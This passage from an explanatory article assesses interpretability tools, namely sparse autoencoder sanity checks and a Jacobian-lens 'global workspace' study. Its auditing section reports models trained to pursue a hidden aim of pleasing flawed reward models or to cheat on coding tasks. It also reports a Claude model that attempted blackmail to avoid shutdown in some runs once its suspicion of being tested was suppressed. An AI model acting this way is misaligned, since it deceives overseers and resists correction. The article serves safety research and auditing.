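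*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model intact and randomized part of the autoencoder. In one baseline, the directions d stayed close to their random starting points (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). This baseline had an auto-interpretability score of 0.88, against 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. In another design, the baseline explained 79% of the variance in the activations, against 85% for the fully trained autoencoder.

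This baseline is less random than it sounds. Suppose r is the random starting direction and f is a useful direction at right angles to it. Training can reach

d = 0.8r + 0.6f,

which is within the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with f. In Gemma-2-2B, the main model in the study, activations have 2,304 dimensions, and the similarity between two random directions is typically about 0.02. The baseline can therefore learn a great deal. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the variance explained fell to 58%.

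They also tested interventions by replacing some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. Fully trained autoencoders scored 0.72 to 0.74 on this test, and those with fixed random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62. Training helped, but random directions were enough to get most of the score, so without this control the trained autoencoders would have looked better than they were.

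For a test with known causes, they built artificial activations from 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions (one found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions, so the task was solvable. When some directions were much more common than others, as researchers find in practice, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

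Autoencoders also have trouble with step 7. Madsen and colleagues cite work in which different random seeds produced different sets of latents from the same model.

### The global workspace claim

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude models have a small set of internal representations that they can put into words and use in reasoning. Nobody designed the models to have this set, so the finding is closer to a true case of free interpretability. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which information becomes consciously accessible when a shared workspace broadcasts it to many brain processes. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have subjective experiences.

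Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts from the same kind of derivative as a saliency map. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in a position's vector h would affect the final-layer vectors at that position and later ones. They average the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

Multiplying an activation by J, and then by the model's output matrix, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce. The lens needs no training of its own. It also gives each token a direction, and the researchers use the term "J-space" for the vectors that can be built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

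For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens listed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activation. For example, an activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would now have 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant", with everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

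| Step | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear prediction | Swapping a concept should change reports and flexible reasoning, but not routine processing | Passed for swaps |
| 2. Random model | Random directions and random attention heads, but no untrained model in the main text | Untested |
| 3. Need | Removing the ten strongest lens directions at each position nearly eliminated correct answers to two-step questions | Passed for some tasks |
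| 4. Intervention | Swaps produced the predicted answer to 54% to 70% of two-step questions, depending on the model | Passed, with many failures |
| 5. Planted cause | Relevant words appeared in two models trained to have hidden faults | Passed when testers knew the fault |
| 6. Useful task | The lens found known intermediate steps better than two simpler lenses | Mixed: auditing rests largely on case studies |
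| 7. New models | Several Claude models, and one model before and after post-training | Mixed: no other architecture |

The best evidence comes from an experiment that separated the J-space from the rest of the activation. Gurnee and colleagues found a direction for each unspoken step, such as "China", without using the lens. They split each direction into a part inside the J-space, which had roughly 10% to 15% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of cases, and in 6% when they held the relevant J-space values fixed.

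Reading the lens is less reliable than intervening with it. When a model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whether the model had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, continue the passage or spot a sentence in another language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named and changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it had no effect on continuing the passage or spotting the sentence in another language. So a word in the lens, like a bright word on an attention map, doesn't show that the output depends on it.

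The researchers call tasks that don't need the J-space "automatic", and suggest that the word could be defined this way. Under that definition, the claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space could never fail. The researchers acknowledge that they can't yet predict which tasks will need it. Removing the J-space did divide tasks sensibly, since it barely affected judging sentiment but badly impaired translation and sonnet writing. It also affected mathematics problems much less when the model could write out its steps, which suggests that the text was carrying results the model would otherwise have held internally.

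The missing control in step 2 hardly weakens the swap results, because an untrained model has no correct answers to redirect. The control matters more for claims about the network's structure, such as the finding that MLP layers amplify lens directions about ten times as strongly as random ones. Randomizing the weights would show how much of this amplification comes from training and how much from the architecture or how the lens is built.

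One model with a planted fault had been trained to pursue a hidden aim of pleasing flawed reward models, the systems that score answers during training. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens even for unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never in a model without that aim. The other model had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in the lens on ordinary coding requests. These words were already common after the model had read documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, so they may reflect what a model has read as well as what it will do. The testers also knew which words to look for. Testers using saliency maps likewise needed to know what to look for when the planted cue was unfamiliar.

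For auditing, the obvious baseline is reading the model's own text. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. In 71% of runs it wrote that the situation was a test, and it attempted blackmail in none of the 180 runs. When the researchers removed lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it wrote this in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. The intervention shows that these directions affected the model's behaviour. But a monitor reading the stated reasoning would already have noticed the model's suspicion most of the time. The lens adds more when the text doesn't reveal what the auditor is looking for, as with the hidden aim.

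Further training can also change what the lens finds. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task, then tested it without interruptions. Its average dishonesty score on reports about fabricated software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more common in the lens. Removing the directions for those words raised the score to 0.22, so in this case the new words corresponded to a change in behaviour. A later training method might add the words without changing the behaviour, which is a reason to repeat the intervention for each new method.

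Independent tests would help most with step 7. The team released its code, and Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explanatory article, aims to reproduce a small example on an open model. Anthropic also invited outside experts to comment. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain that they had several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers before writing their commentary, and that the report was still changing during that time, partly in response to their questions. Such criticism can improve a study but doesn't replace replication.

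### Discarding a useful signal

A procedure with seven ways to fail can also lead people to reject something useful. The J-space never explained more than 10% of the activation, so it would look unimportant if judged by that measure alone. When the researchers asked a model to think of something and name it, the J-space part of a concept's direction carried only 6% to 7% of the variance. Yet swapping that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. A high share of explained variance can also make something look more useful than it is, as it did with the sparse autoencoders.

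A test may also fail because the tool is limited. The Jacobian lens has directions only for single tokens, so it can represent "blackmail" only by a fragment, "black". Swapping the first fragments of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" did not change a model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. Gurnee and colleagues then built directions for whole words from passages in which each word was the natural continuation. With these, the same swap changed the answer from "Russian" to "German", so it would have been wrong to reject the workspace claim because of the first result.

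Madsen and colleagues' definition helps avoid this error because it ties faithfulness to specific interventions and a specific tolerance. If a plain gradient works for a small change in an applicant's income but fails for a large one, the claim should be narrowed. Heap and colleagues likewise call the usual autoencoder scores "useful but insufficient", and Korznikov and colleagues criticize the evaluation methods rather than autoencoders in general.

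The safest way to use a partial signal is to find leads and then check them by intervention, as researchers did when a heatmap highlighted the source tag on photographs of horses. A false lead results in one extra experiment, but a fault that produces no signal can go unfixed. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space.
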